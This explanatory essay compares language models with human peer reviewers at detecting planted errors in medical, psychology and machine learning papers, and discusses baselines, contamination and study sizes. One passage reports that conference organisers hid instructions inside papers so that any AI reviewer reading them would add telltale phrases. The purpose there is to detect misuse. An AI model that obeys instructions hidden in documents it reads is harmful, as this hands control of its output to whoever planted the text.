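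All three prompts told GPT-4 to look for false claims. In a pilot test with another short paper, Liu and Shah also asked it simply to write a review, and its answers were much less useful. The BMJ had asked its reviewers for an ordinary review, so GPT-4 had an advantage over them.

Liu and Shah called GPT-4's rate comparable to that of human reviewers, but the tasks were too different for the numbers to support a comparison. Each BMJ reviewer had to find nine major errors in a full clinical trial report, while GPT-4 had to find one in a short text, with a prompt indicating that there might be an error. People given the same 13 papers and prompts might have found four errors or all 13.

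None of the six papers in which GPT-4 missed the error contained a complete proof of the false claim, so GPT-4 could not just look for a faulty step and needed outside knowledge to tell that the claim was false. Similarly, the BMJ's reviewers seldom noticed errors about how a study related to earlier research. GPT-4 also raised false alarms about two of the 13 papers.

GPT-4 did worse when it had to judge papers. Liu and Shah wrote ten pairs of abstracts in which one was clearly better, and GPT-4 chose the worse abstract in six of the ten pairs. Its mistakes included favouring a positive result, as the orthopaedic reviewers had, and being swayed by bombastic language. Liu and Shah concluded that a model could help with specific parts of a review but could not yet evaluate a whole paper.

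### The BMJ's manuscripts, two decades later

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California reported a test of 15 language models, none specially trained in medical reviewing, on the BMJ's own manuscripts. The team's paper, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, appeared on medRxiv, a website for medical papers that have not yet been peer reviewed.

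The best model found 96% of the planted errors and the human reviewers found 27%, according to the Polish technology site GeekWeek. The weakest model found 53%, according to Gomenyuk (2026) in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a report for the Russian science magazine N + 1.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, the best model | 96% |
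| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86% |
| The weakest of the 15 models | 53% |
| Human reviewers in the BMJ trial | 27% |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored between 66% and 89%. A journal that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to send confidential manuscripts to an AI company. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review, while the people in the BMJ trial took a little under two hours.

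The researchers also prepared a second set of manuscripts from 58 randomised trials published in 2026. Gomenyuk reports that they contained the same 14 types of error as the BMJ's manuscripts. The press accounts differ on what the best result, 99%, measures. GeekWeek presents it as the highest score on the 2026 trials, while Gomenyuk describes it as the share of serious errors that Claude Opus 5.5 found. Both could be true, if Opus 5.5 found 99% of the serious errors in the newer trials. The BMJ's reviewers never saw those trials, so the models' results on them can't be compared with a human score.

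Two other language models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without being told who had written them. In the BMJ trial, two people did the scoring. A model may be more likely than a person to count a vague remark as a hit, and long, fluent reviews give it more remarks to count. Both scorers also come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude Opus 5.5. The fixed key limits how much they could favour that model's reviews, since they only had to decide whether a review mentioned a particular error. Having them score some of the original human reports would test whether they arrive at the same 27%.

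The scores are averages of some kind. The BMJ's three manuscripts contained 42 errors in all, so a model that found 39 would score 93%, and one that found 40 would score 95%. GPT-6.1 Sol's 94% therefore can't come from a single reading in which each error counted as either found or missed. It must combine several readings, the verdicts of two scorers who sometimes disagreed, or results from other manuscripts.

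### Where the 27% comes from

In the 2008 paper, reviewers detected 29%, 30% and 33% of the major errors in the three manuscripts, which had nine each. These rates are all higher than 27%, but they exclude the five minor errors in each manuscript, of which reviewers mentioned between 0.85 and 1.09 on average. Counting both kinds, reviewers found an average of a little over 11 of the 42 errors across the three manuscripts, or between 26% and 27%.

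Untrained reviewers also found an average of 27% of the major errors. But Rust's team used all 14 types of error in its newer manuscripts, so it probably counted all 14 for the human reviewers too. In that case, its 27% figure includes many reviewers who had just been trained to appraise clinical trials.

The best model found about three times as many errors as the average reviewer, whether the human figure is 27% or 33%.

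Reviewers differed so much, though, that the average is not the only useful comparison. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment that appears to be the BMJ's, in which nearly a quarter of the reviewers found at most one of nine significant errors. A reviewer one standard deviation above the average on the first BMJ manuscript found about 4.5 of the nine major errors, or 50%. By this measure, the weakest model in Rust's test was therefore about as good as a strong human reviewer.

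The best models did much better than that. In the BMJ's 1998 experiment, which used a different manuscript, none of the 221 reviewers found more than five of the eight weaknesses, or 63%. Even the best reviewer would probably have found a smaller share of the errors than Claude Opus 5.5 did.

### Did the models already know the answers?

The BMJ's researchers published their manuscripts and descriptions of the planted errors on the journal's website. Much of the text used to train language models comes from the internet, so a model's training data may include both. The model could then repeat the published errors without working out what was wrong with the trials.

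Rust's team added the 58 trials from 2026 to address the possibility that the models remembered the originals. GeekWeek reports that most of these trials appeared after the models' training ended, and that the models had no internet access during the test, so they couldn't look up the originals. If the models had relied on memory, they should have done much worse on the new trials. They did at least as well, if GeekWeek is right that the 99% belongs to these trials.

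Using new manuscripts rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, but they still contained the same 14 types of error. A model trained on the BMJ's descriptions might have learned what kinds of flaw such a test contains and where to look for them. But any textbook on clinical trials covers most of these flaws, and a reviewer who learned them there isn't cheating. An editor would want a model to recognise biased randomisation in a trial that wasn't in its training data, however it learned to do so.

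The wording of a planted error may also help models find it, since a sentence rewritten in a published paper can clash with the rest in style or logic. Comparing models' results on altered papers with their results on papers that originally contained the same mistakes would show how much such clues help.

### Different instructions, different standards

According to GeekWeek, the researchers also acknowledged that nobody had told the BMJ's reviewers to list every error, so many may have stopped after finding one serious enough to justify rejection. Nihar Shah, who had tested GPT-4 with Ryan Liu three years earlier, told *Science* that comparing the average model with the average person is a little unfair because a model won't stop looking.

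Early stopping would have to be extreme to account for the whole gap. If the BMJ's reviewers had noticed 96% of the errors and mentioned 27%, they would have left out almost three of every four they noticed. If they had noticed only as many as the weakest model found, they would have left out about half, which is easier to believe.

Shah's objection also matters less to an editor than to someone who wants to know whether models are better than people at spotting errors, because an editor can use only what is in the report. If a model lists twelve flaws and a person lists three, the editor gets more information from the model's report, even if the person could have listed twelve.

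Neither GeekWeek nor Gomenyuk quotes the models' prompt, which matters for the comparison. If it told the models to find every methodological flaw, they did a directed search while the human reviewers did an open review. GPT-4 gave much better answers when Liu and Shah asked it about errors than when they asked it for a review, and newer models may also report less when asked for an ordinary review. The fairest comparison with the 27% would use the exact instructions that the BMJ gave its reviewers in 2001.

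The date also matters because the models can draw on today's reporting standards, and GeekWeek points out that some of these were not yet in common use in 2008. The human reviews are even older. The CONSORT reporting standard first appeared in 1996 and was revised in 2001, the year the BMJ trial began. Reviewers today have had 25 more years to get used to it.

Some of the BMJ's reviewers, however, had just spent a day learning to appraise randomised trials and still found only 33% to 35% of the major errors. Longer experience with the standards might help more than a day's course, and reviewers today might find 40% or 50%. They would have to improve far more than the trained reviewers did to come near the best models. Some of the planted errors had little to do with new standards. Researchers knew long before 2001 that a trial needs unbiased randomisation, but many of the BMJ's reviewers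 did not mention its absence.

### Errors reported in unaltered papers

Rust's team also gave the models unaltered papers, to see whether they would report errors where nobody had planted any. According to GeekWeek, they did so in 14% to 29% of cases. None of the main experiments with human reviewers had included this test.

These controls show that the models didn't score well by flagging everything, because a model that did so would also have flagged every unaltered paper. The best models distinguished altered papers from unaltered ones much more clearly than the model in Fox and colleagues' experiment distinguished faulty doctors' notes from intact ones.

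Even so, a rate of 14% to 29% could be a serious nuisance, depending on what counts as a case. If each paper is one case, an editor would get unfounded warnings about one or two of every seven sound papers. If each of the 14 types of error is a separate case in every paper, the editor would get two to four unfounded warnings per paper.

On the second reading, most warnings about uncommon errors would be wrong. Suppose one trial in ten has a particular error, and a model finds it in 96% of the trials that have it. In 1,000 trials, the model would flag 96 of the 100 with the error, but also between 126 and 261 of the 900 without it. Only 27% to 43% of its warnings would be correct. Every error on the list was present in the BMJ's manuscripts, so a test on those manuscripts alone can't reveal this problem.

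Some of the warnings about unaltered papers were probably right. The papers came from leading journals, including JAMA and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and the models' most common complaint was that the results did not sufficiently support the conclusions. That error could plausibly occur without being planted, and 68% of the reviewers in the migraine experiment failed to notice it. An expert would have to check each complaint to determine which were right, so the 14% to 29% can't simply be treated as a false positive rate.

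According to GeekWeek, Rust concluded from the results that leaving the assessment of medical research to people alone is becoming dangerous and unethical, and he said he no longer intends to review any paper without AI. He thinks human reviewers should concentrate on how new a study is and how it fits into its field.

If models check a study's methods and people judge its context, people are left with the task the BMJ's reviewers did worst. Specialists in the topics of the three trials might have done better, but the fact that models have become good at checking methods does not mean people will be good at judging context.

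Gomenyuk is more cautious and compares the models to a spelling checker that flags points for authors to check. He adds that an error in an article doesn't always mean the study itself was flawed. For example, researchers may have randomised patients properly but described the procedure badly. This is a fair warning about using the results, but it applies equally to human reviewers, who also see only the manuscript.

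### The same kind of test in psychology

Models' detection rates depend on the test, as people's do. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. He tested nine set-ups of general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and two commercial reviewing services. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71 of the 100, and Reviewer3, one of the commercial services, found the fewest, 30.

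The same models found close to 100% of the errors in Litvak's first set, which was too easy to tell the systems apart. He revised the errors until they were hard enough to do so, partly by deleting text instead of adding mistakes. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

All eleven systems missed the same seven errors, all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the authors' statements about preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting data) and about having reported all their measures. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published only those that worked, so a careful reviewer might ask.

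Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has to expect the missing statement. Human reviewers struggle with omissions too. In the study of BioMed Central journals, they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in trial manuscripts. Litvak's experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have noticed the seven omissions that the models missed.

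Different systems often found different errors. Together, the general models found 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the commercial services raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times did not help. A journal would therefore benefit more from running a second model than from running the same one again.

The pooled result also shows that treating all errors as equally hard to find is misleading. If each system had missed errors independently and at random, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100. Instead, all eleven missed the same seven, because some errors were nearly impossible for any of the systems to detect.

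The number of comments also differed widely. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 errors. When set to reason less before answering, it made 704 comments and found 66. Reviewer3 made 125 comments and found 30 errors, so about one comment in four identified a planted error, compared with one in seven for GPT-5.5 at its best. An editor with little time might prefer Reviewer3's shorter list.

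Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right. Many may have identified errors that were in the papers before he altered them, and many may have been wrong. He also relied on a language model for most of the scoring and checked only some of its decisions. He warns that differences of a few errors mean little with a sample this small.

### Why the human figure doesn't transfer

Results from other fields vary just as much. Litvak reports that Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and that their best system found 71.6% of them. Zubeldia and colleagues (2026), who also measured false positives, report detection rates of up to 81% on machine learning papers.

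| Test | Papers | Best model or system | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shah, 2023 | 13 short computer science papers, one error each | GPT-4 | 54% |
| Xi and colleagues, 2025 | Recent AI papers with a rewritten claim | GPT 5 | 39% within ten guesses |
| Litvak, 2026 | Ten psychology papers, ten errors each | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Rust and colleagues, 2026 | Three BMJ trial reports, 14 errors each | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% |

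Better models account for some of these differences. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in Litvak's test and might have found more than 71 of the errors in it. But model age doesn't explain why GPT 5 scored lower than GPT-4 had two years earlier. GPT 5 had to find a subtle change in a full paper, while GPT-4 had nine attempts at a short text.

The share of planted errors that reviewers find depends on how hard the errors are to spot, so the BMJ's 27%, the best-known human figure, can't serve as the human baseline for these tests. AI found 71% of the errors Litvak planted in psychology papers, but the 27% is for a different set of errors, planted by Black. Psychologists reading Litvak's papers might find 10% of the errors or 60%.

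Human reviewers found only 8% of the errors in one orthopaedic manuscript but 30% of the major errors in one BMJ manuscript, though both were reports of clinical trials. Reviewers in a different field would also differ in what they know, how long they take and what journals ask of them.

Rust's comparison avoids the worst of this because the models and the people read the same three manuscripts. Its weaknesses are that the people and the models had different instructions, and that the human reviews were written 25 years before the machine ones. A new study could remove both weaknesses by recruiting reviewers today and giving them the same manuscripts and prompt as the models.

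### Comparisons with today's reviewers

Several researchers have compared models with present-day reviewers, but they judged whole reviews instead of counting planted errors. King and Worthington used reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on papers before the authors submit them to a journal. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026) reports that King and Worthington took 134 human reviews of 124 papers, had Claude Opus review the same papers, and used another model, GPT-5.5, to judge which review in each pair was better. It rated the AI review better every time.

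A model may rate a review higher because another model's style resembles its own, so King and Worthington also gave ten randomly chosen pairs to three former journal editors. The editors preferred the AI review 87% of the time, or in 26 of 30 judgements if each editor judged all ten pairs. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.5's verdict was due only to style, but the editors saw reviews of very few papers.

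King and Worthington had expected to find a justification for human reviewing, and therefore for rapidPeer, so they had little reason to favour the AI reviewers. King told Inside Higher Ed that human reviewers, unlike the AI, try not to offend authors. This would give the AI an advantage if human reviewers withhold some criticisms, as some of the planted-error experiments suggest they might.

The AI reviews also scored higher on average in all seven areas that the judges rated, including methods and weaknesses. The weaknesses score does not measure detection rate, however, because the judges had no answer key to show them what a review had missed. They could see whether a review described weaknesses clearly and in detail, but they would have had to study the paper closely to tell whether those weaknesses were real.

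In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave accepts that the AI reviews won reliably on nearly every measure, but argues that King and Worthington claim more than their evidence shows. He gave their paper to Claude Opus 5.5 with the prompt they had used for their own AI reviews, and the model recommended a major revision. A good review can find plenty to improve in a sound study, so this doesn't refute the paper, but anyone who trusts the method has some reason to take the recommendation seriously.

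Musgrave also has a more political worry. A reviewing prompt contains somebody's standards of good research, and a journal that used it for every submission could fix those standards in place for years. King and Worthington similarly worry that AI reviews may push research towards conventional ideas. An experiment with planted errors would not detect either problem, because everyone agrees in advance that the planted errors are wrong.

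Studies at journals have produced mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a sister journal of the BMJ, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors who did not know which reviews came from a model rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

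These results need not contradict each other. They come from different models, and the *BMJ Open* study looked at the points reviewers raised, while the cardiology editors gave ratings. A reviewer who raises two unusual and important points may get a lower rating than one who comments competently on every part of the manuscript.

The BMJ's publisher has also begun comparing AI and human reviews, and will eventually cover 200 submissions to four of its journals. In the early results, the model's reviews matched or beat the human ones on a few aspects of quality, with an average score of 4.0 for being constructive, against 3.0 for the human reviews. The researchers also plan to ask authors what they think of the AI reviews. Another comparison, at journals in the Nature family, draws on the judgements of 45 scientists.

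Such studies measure whether editors, authors and other scientists find a model's review useful, which planted-error tests don't. They also use real manuscripts, so nobody has to decide in advance which errors count. But judges can be impressed by a review that misses the most serious flaw. In the BMJ training trial, editors' ratings hardly changed when reviewers found one more major error out of nine. A model could therefore get much higher quality ratings than human reviewers without finding more errors, or find many more errors and get almost the same ratings.

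## What the figures cannot say about machine learning research

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that planted errors in machine learning papers and counted how many of them human reviewers reported. Suitable test manuscripts do exist. Xi and colleagues made 713, each with one planted error, from papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In both studies, only language models reviewed the manuscripts.

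Anyone estimating how many planted errors human reviewers would find in machine learning papers therefore has to use a figure from medical journals. That would be reasonable if reviewers in the two fields looked for similar errors under similar conditions.

### The BMJ's errors and their counterparts

Each manuscript in the BMJ training trial had nine major errors. The table pairs each error with the nearest fault in a typical machine learning paper, in which researchers train a model on one set of data and measure its performance on another, the test set.

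| Major error in the BMJ's manuscripts | Nearest machine learning counterpart | Can a reader see the counterpart in the manuscript? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor justification for the study | The paper ignores an earlier method that already solves the problem | Only a reader who knows the earlier work |
| Biased randomisation | The test set overlaps the training data | Only if the authors describe the overlap |
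| No sample size calculation | Too few test questions or training runs to rule out chance | Usually |
| Outcome measure of unknown reliability and validity | A benchmark or automatic grader that nobody has checked against experts | Usually |
| No intention-to-treat analysis | The authors leave out training runs that failed | Only if the authors mention it |
| Poor response rate | None, except in studies that survey people | – |
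| Unjustified conclusions | A claim of general ability based on a few benchmarks | Yes |
| Abstract and results disagree | The same error | Yes |
| The number of patients differs between parts of the paper | The number of test questions differs between parts of the paper | Yes |

Some of these pairs are debatable. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in the group that chance assigned, even if the patient stopped the treatment. Leaving out failed training runs resembles breaking that rule, because both remove bad results after the fact, but a crashed program differs from a patient who stopped treatment. Biased randomisation could also be paired with adjusting older machine learning methods less carefully than the new one, because both make a comparison unfair.

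The error that the BMJ's reviewers caught most often was in how patients were assigned to groups, which a trial report usually describes in a sentence or two. A comparable error is harder to see in a machine learning paper. The paper may say that the test data were separate from the training data, and its authors may believe it, while copies of the test questions sit somewhere in a training set of millions of documents. A machine learning version of the BMJ's test would lose its easiest item unless the paper given to reviewers stated the overlap openly.

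None of the nine errors concerns a proof or a formula, yet many machine learning papers depend on both. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for errors in published machine learning papers, and 54% of the mistakes it flagged were mathematical. That share partly reflects what the model was good at finding. Still, an editor cannot use a detection rate for flaws in clinical trials to estimate how often reviewers check a derivation line by line.

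### Faults outside the manuscript

Many of the faults that can ruin a machine learning result leave no trace in the paper:

- In the data, the test set may contain near-copies of training examples, or many of its labels may be wrong.
- In the code, the script that calculates the scores may count unanswered questions as correct, or the program may use the test data when it rescales the training data.
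- In the logs, which record every run, a reader might learn that the authors tried 200 settings and kept the one with the best test score, or that they gave their own method far more adjustment than its rivals.

Suppose a team trains a model to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays. Many patients have several X-rays, and the paper says that the team put all of each patient's images in either the training data or the test data. But a mistake in the script splits the data by image, so the model can do well on the test by recognising patients it saw in training. Because the manuscript describes the right procedure, even an expert reviewer could read it closely without finding the error.

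No reading test can measure how often reviewers detect a fault that the manuscript doesn't reveal, because a planted error has to be noticeable from the text. If the experimenters add a clue, the fault is no longer hidden. Alharbi gives an example in which a sentence about separate training and test data is changed to state that the researchers trained and evaluated on the same data, while another section still describes separate sets. A reader can catch this by comparing the two passages, but a paper with a real overlap seldom includes a passage that discloses it.

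A reviewer can still suspect a hidden fault and ask the authors to check for it. Such requests are useful but hard to score, because a reviewer who asks every team whether its test data overlap its training data will sometimes be right without having noticed anything about the particular paper.

Readers can miss faults in trial reports too, since they can't see whether the hospital staff followed the randomisation procedure in the methods section. Nobody can rerun a clinical trial from its files, but outsiders can often rerun a machine learning experiment. Researchers at SAI Labs tried this with 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML in 2026, according to Qazinform. AI agents extracted the main claims, downloaded the supporting materials and reran experiments where they could. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34, and more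 than 80% of the claims in only eight.

The other papers were not necessarily wrong. An agent can fail because a file is missing, the original experiment needed more computing power, or the agent itself made a mistake. But a failed rerun at least gives somebody a reason to look at the code, which careful reading of a sound-looking manuscript would not.

### People who looked for bugs in code

OpenAI has tested how well people find planted errors in code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. These descriptions served as the answer key. Other contractors and CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, then reviewed code for bugs.

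The models caught more of the bugs than the paid reviewers. When people compared critiques of natural errors in ChatGPT's code, they preferred the model's to the human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false complaints.

Both sides were deliberately searching the same material for errors, so this comparison is fairer than most of those with the BMJ's reviewers. It is still a poor substitute for a test of machine learning reviewers. The programs were short answers to users' requests, whereas the code behind a research paper may run to thousands of lines, and a bug in it may matter only with a particular dataset. The checkers were contractors, not researchers who knew the method.

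CriticGPT is far behind current models, so its score is of historical interest. Later systems have kept parts of its approach. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built uses a second model to remove complaints from the first that look false, and the agents at SAI Labs ran code as well as reading it. OpenAI's comparison of people working with and without a model is still relevant because many reviewers now have access to one.

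### Reviewing at a conference

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which review thousands of papers at once. ICLR received 1,013 submissions in 2018, according to Bianchi and colleagues. Alharbi counted 19,814 for 2026, which needed about 80,000 reviews at four per paper. If every reviewer took four papers, the conference would need about 20,000 reviewers.

Four reviewers per paper is more than a medical journal normally uses. If each found 29% of the planted errors, as the BMJ's reviewers did with the first manuscript, and the errors varied in difficulty as in the earlier example (three easy, six hard), the four together would find about 62%. For a model that might replace the whole panel, 62% would be a better comparison than 29%. But nobody has measured whether a machine learning reviewer finds 29%, or whether four of them find the same errors as often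 as the example assumes.

The reviewers are also recruited differently. Those in the BMJ trial had agreed to take part, whereas ICML requires people who submit papers to review other submissions, as Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* explains. This requirement brings in people who are active in the field, some of whom may know the topic better than the BMJ's reviewers knew theirs, but it also brings in people who would rather not review.

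Journal and conference reviewers both usually have a few weeks. The BMJ's reviewers had one manuscript to read in that time, while a conference reviewer generally has several papers due on the same day. At NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, a paper's main text can run to ten pages, and an appendix often adds proofs and extra experiments. Conferences generally let reviewers decide how much of the appendix to read and whether to open any code supplied with the paper.

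At the large conferences, authors can reply to the reviews before the decision. A reviewer who suspects that the test data overlap the training data can ask, and may get an answer or a new experiment within days. The BMJ's assessors counted only the errors that reviewers noted in their first reports, since the altered manuscripts had no real authors to reply. To measure what the whole conference process finds, experimenters would have to pose as authors and answer reviewers' questions without revealing the planted flaw or lying more than the test requires.

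A conference review may also be written by AI. Semafor reports that ICML's organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out, telling any AI system that read them to put telltale phrases in its review. They caught about 2% of authors breaking the rules on AI reviewing and rejected their papers. Another AI conference found in 2025 that 21% of its reviews were probably AI-generated. Experimenters who used reviews from such a conference as a human baseline would partly be comparing AI reviews with other AI reviews.

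Some of these differences should raise the detection rate and others should lower it, so the BMJ's figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound for machine learning. Reviewers who know the subfield should catch more errors, especially errors of context, while tired reviewers with many papers and a long appendix to read should catch fewer.

### Errors left in published papers

The closest evidence from machine learning research concerns errors that remain after review. Bianchi and colleagues randomly sampled 2,500 published papers: 1,600 from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). Their checker, built on GPT-5, looked for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculation or a table that contradicts the text. It did not assess novelty, writing quality or experimental design.

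The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Most were small, such as a mismatch between 500 optimisation steps in one paper's text and 1,000 in its table. Others were serious, including one in a paper on optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system through a series of actions. The paper compares a fixed rule for choosing actions with choosing them at random, and its proof divides the probability of an action under the rule by its probability under random choice. But the rule always picks a single action from a continuous range, so all its probability is on one point and the ratio doesn't exist. The mistake invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

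Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of the checker's flags, from 60 papers, and confirmed that 263 (83.2%) were right. Wrong flags typically came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text, such as a lost square root sign. To measure how many errors the checker missed, they made three copies of each of five papers written by team members and planted six mistakes in every copy. The checker found 60% of the 90 planted errors on average, with a higher rate for mathematical mistakes (66.7%) than for wrong cross-references (53.8%).

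From these two rates, we can estimate how many such mistakes a published paper contains. If 83.2% of 4.66 flags are right, a paper has about 3.9 confirmed mistakes, and if those are 60% of the total, the total is about 6.5. The estimate is rough because the 60 papers were not typical, since each had at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake, and because natural errors may be harder or easier to find than those the team planted.

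The people who confirmed the flags had also built the checker. They had no answer key for the published papers, and someone who reads a confident explanation of a mistake may be inclined to accept it. This is less of a risk with mathematics than with judgements about design. For one theorem about graphs, they constructed a counterexample that any reader can verify. The checker and the human checkers agreed less about how serious the mistakes were. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as potentially substantive and the human checkers rated 86, but only 62 were on both lists.

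The average number of mistakes flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer papers don't fully explain this, because the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. Authors may be making more mistakes, or reviewers may be catching fewer. The checker may also be wrongly flagging more mistakes in newer papers, which differ more from its training data. Bianchi and colleagues give one precision figure for all years together, so their results don't rule this out.

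None of these numbers measures the share of mistakes that human reviewers find. Calculating that would require knowing how many mistakes the papers contained at submission. If a typical submission had eight such mistakes and the published version has 6.5, the review process removed about a fifth of them, but if the submission had 13, it removed half. Authors also add mistakes when they revise.

Reviews at ICLR are public, but they are hard to compare with the errors in accepted papers. Alharbi explains that the public PDF of an accepted paper is the final version, and the conference shows earlier versions only to authors and organisers. A search of the Internet Archive for copies saved during the review period recovered only 16. Rejected papers are more promising, because their public version is the one that reviewers read. Experts could list the errors in a sample of them and check which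 errors the reviewers mentioned. The result would apply only to natural errors in weaker papers, and the list of errors, like every such list, would be incomplete.

The published-paper study also covers different kinds of error from the BMJ's test. Most of the BMJ's nine major errors concern how researchers designed, analysed or interpreted a study, but the checker was instructed to ignore experimental design. It would therefore pass a paper with correct algebra and a contaminated test set.

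### What a usable baseline needs

In the position paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and argued that many were too weak to support a comparison with AI. They want testers to define the group of people the baseline represents, recruit enough of them, give humans and AI comparable tasks, and report their methods. In a test of machine learning reviewers, making the tasks comparable takes most of the effort.

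People and models should read the same manuscripts in the same form. People read a PDF with figures, but many tests give models only the text. In Alharbi's experiment, the models detected fewer errors when they also received the figures. About half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the model had not received.

Human and AI reviewers should also get the same instructions. Alharbi gave two older open-weight models the same altered papers with two different prompts. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to check the paper's claims against its tables and figures. Instructions may affect human reviewers as strongly. Xi and colleagues cite a finding by Lane and colleagues that human reviewers can assess each criterion less well when they have to judge several at once. The best design would randomly assign human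 reviewers to an open review or a directed search and give models both sets of instructions.

Equal time is harder to define, since a model reads a paper in minutes. A sensible rule is to give people as long as a careful reviewer would want, record how long they take, and report the result for an ordinary two-hour review separately. If the model can search the literature or run the code, the people should be able to as well. Testers also have to decide whether human reviewers may use a language model. Many now do, but a ban would measure what people can do alone, so a large study could test both conditions.

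Someone then has to check the complaints that are not on the list of planted errors. If 40 reviewers each make ten other points, that is 400 points to judge, more than the 316 that Bianchi and colleagues went through. The judges should not know whether a person or a model made each point. The test should also include some unaltered papers, as the test by Rust's team did.

Finally, studies should report results for both single reviewers and panels. A conference that wants to add a model to its four reviewers also needs to know which errors the model finds that all four miss, and neither the single-reviewer average nor the panel average shows this.

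Much of the material for such a study already exists, because Xi and colleagues and Alharbi have both released their test sets. A new team would mainly have to recruit reviewers and check their reports. Xi and colleagues planted errors that undermine a paper's main claims, while many of Alharbi's are contradictions between two parts of a paper, which test careful reading more than expertise. Since both sets are public, new models may have been trained on them, so a team testing those models should also plant some fresh errors.

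### How many reviewers and how many errors

The spread of the BMJ's scores gives a rough idea of the size such a study needs. On the first manuscript, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors out of nine, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, or about 21 percentage points. With 40 reviewers of one manuscript, the 95% margin of error for the average is

1.96 × (1.9 / 9) / √40 = 0.065

or ±6.5 percentage points. If the reviewers found 29% on average, the true rate for reviewers like them would probably lie between about 22% and 36%. That is precise enough to show that a model with 96% does better, but not to separate a model with 33% from the average reviewer.

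This margin applies only to those nine errors. Had the experimenters planted nine others, the average might have been quite different, and recruiting more reviewers would not reveal it. The example with three easy errors and six hard ones, which reviewers mention 60% and 13.5% of the time, gives a sense of the scale. The easy errors are 31 points above the average and the hard ones 15.5 points below it, so the standard deviation between errors is about 23 points. If the nine errors are a random sample from a large set with that spread, their choice adds a margin of

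1.96 × 0.23 / √9 = 0.15

or ±15 points, more than twice the margin from the reviewers. Because the two sources of uncertainty are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, here about ±16.5 points.

The same arithmetic shows how to allocate a fixed number of reviewers. In each design below, every manuscript has nine planted errors and every reviewer reads one manuscript.

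| Design | Margin from reviewers | Margin from choice of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 manuscript, 40 reviewers | ±6.5 | ±15 | ±16.5 |
| 1 manuscript, 400 reviewers | ±2 | ±15 | ±15 |
| 4 manuscripts, 10 reviewers each | ±6.5 | ±8 | ±10 |
| 10 manuscripts, 4 reviewers each | ±6.5 | ±5 | ±8 |

Having ten times as many reviewers read one manuscript barely reduces the margin of error, while spreading the original 40 reviewers over ten manuscripts halves it. The ten-manuscript design also gives each manuscript four reviewers, as at ICLR, and uses 90 planted errors, the same number Bianchi and colleagues made for their test.

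These margins could be too small, because machine learning reviewers may differ from one another more than the BMJ's did, and errors in the same paper may resemble each other, in which case nine of them would provide less information than nine independent ones. The margins could also be too large, because the averages for the BMJ's three manuscripts were closer together than random choices of errors would usually produce. Schroter and colleagues put the same number of major errors in each manuscript, and similar kinds of error recurred, so the three manuscripts were not a random sample. A team that plants matched sets of errors will get steadier averages, but they will apply only to errors of those kinds.

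Comparing open review with a directed search takes more reviewers, because each group's result has its own margin of error. If both groups review the same manuscripts and their scores vary as much as the BMJ reviewers' did, a team would need about 70 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, or about 31 in each for a difference of 15 points.
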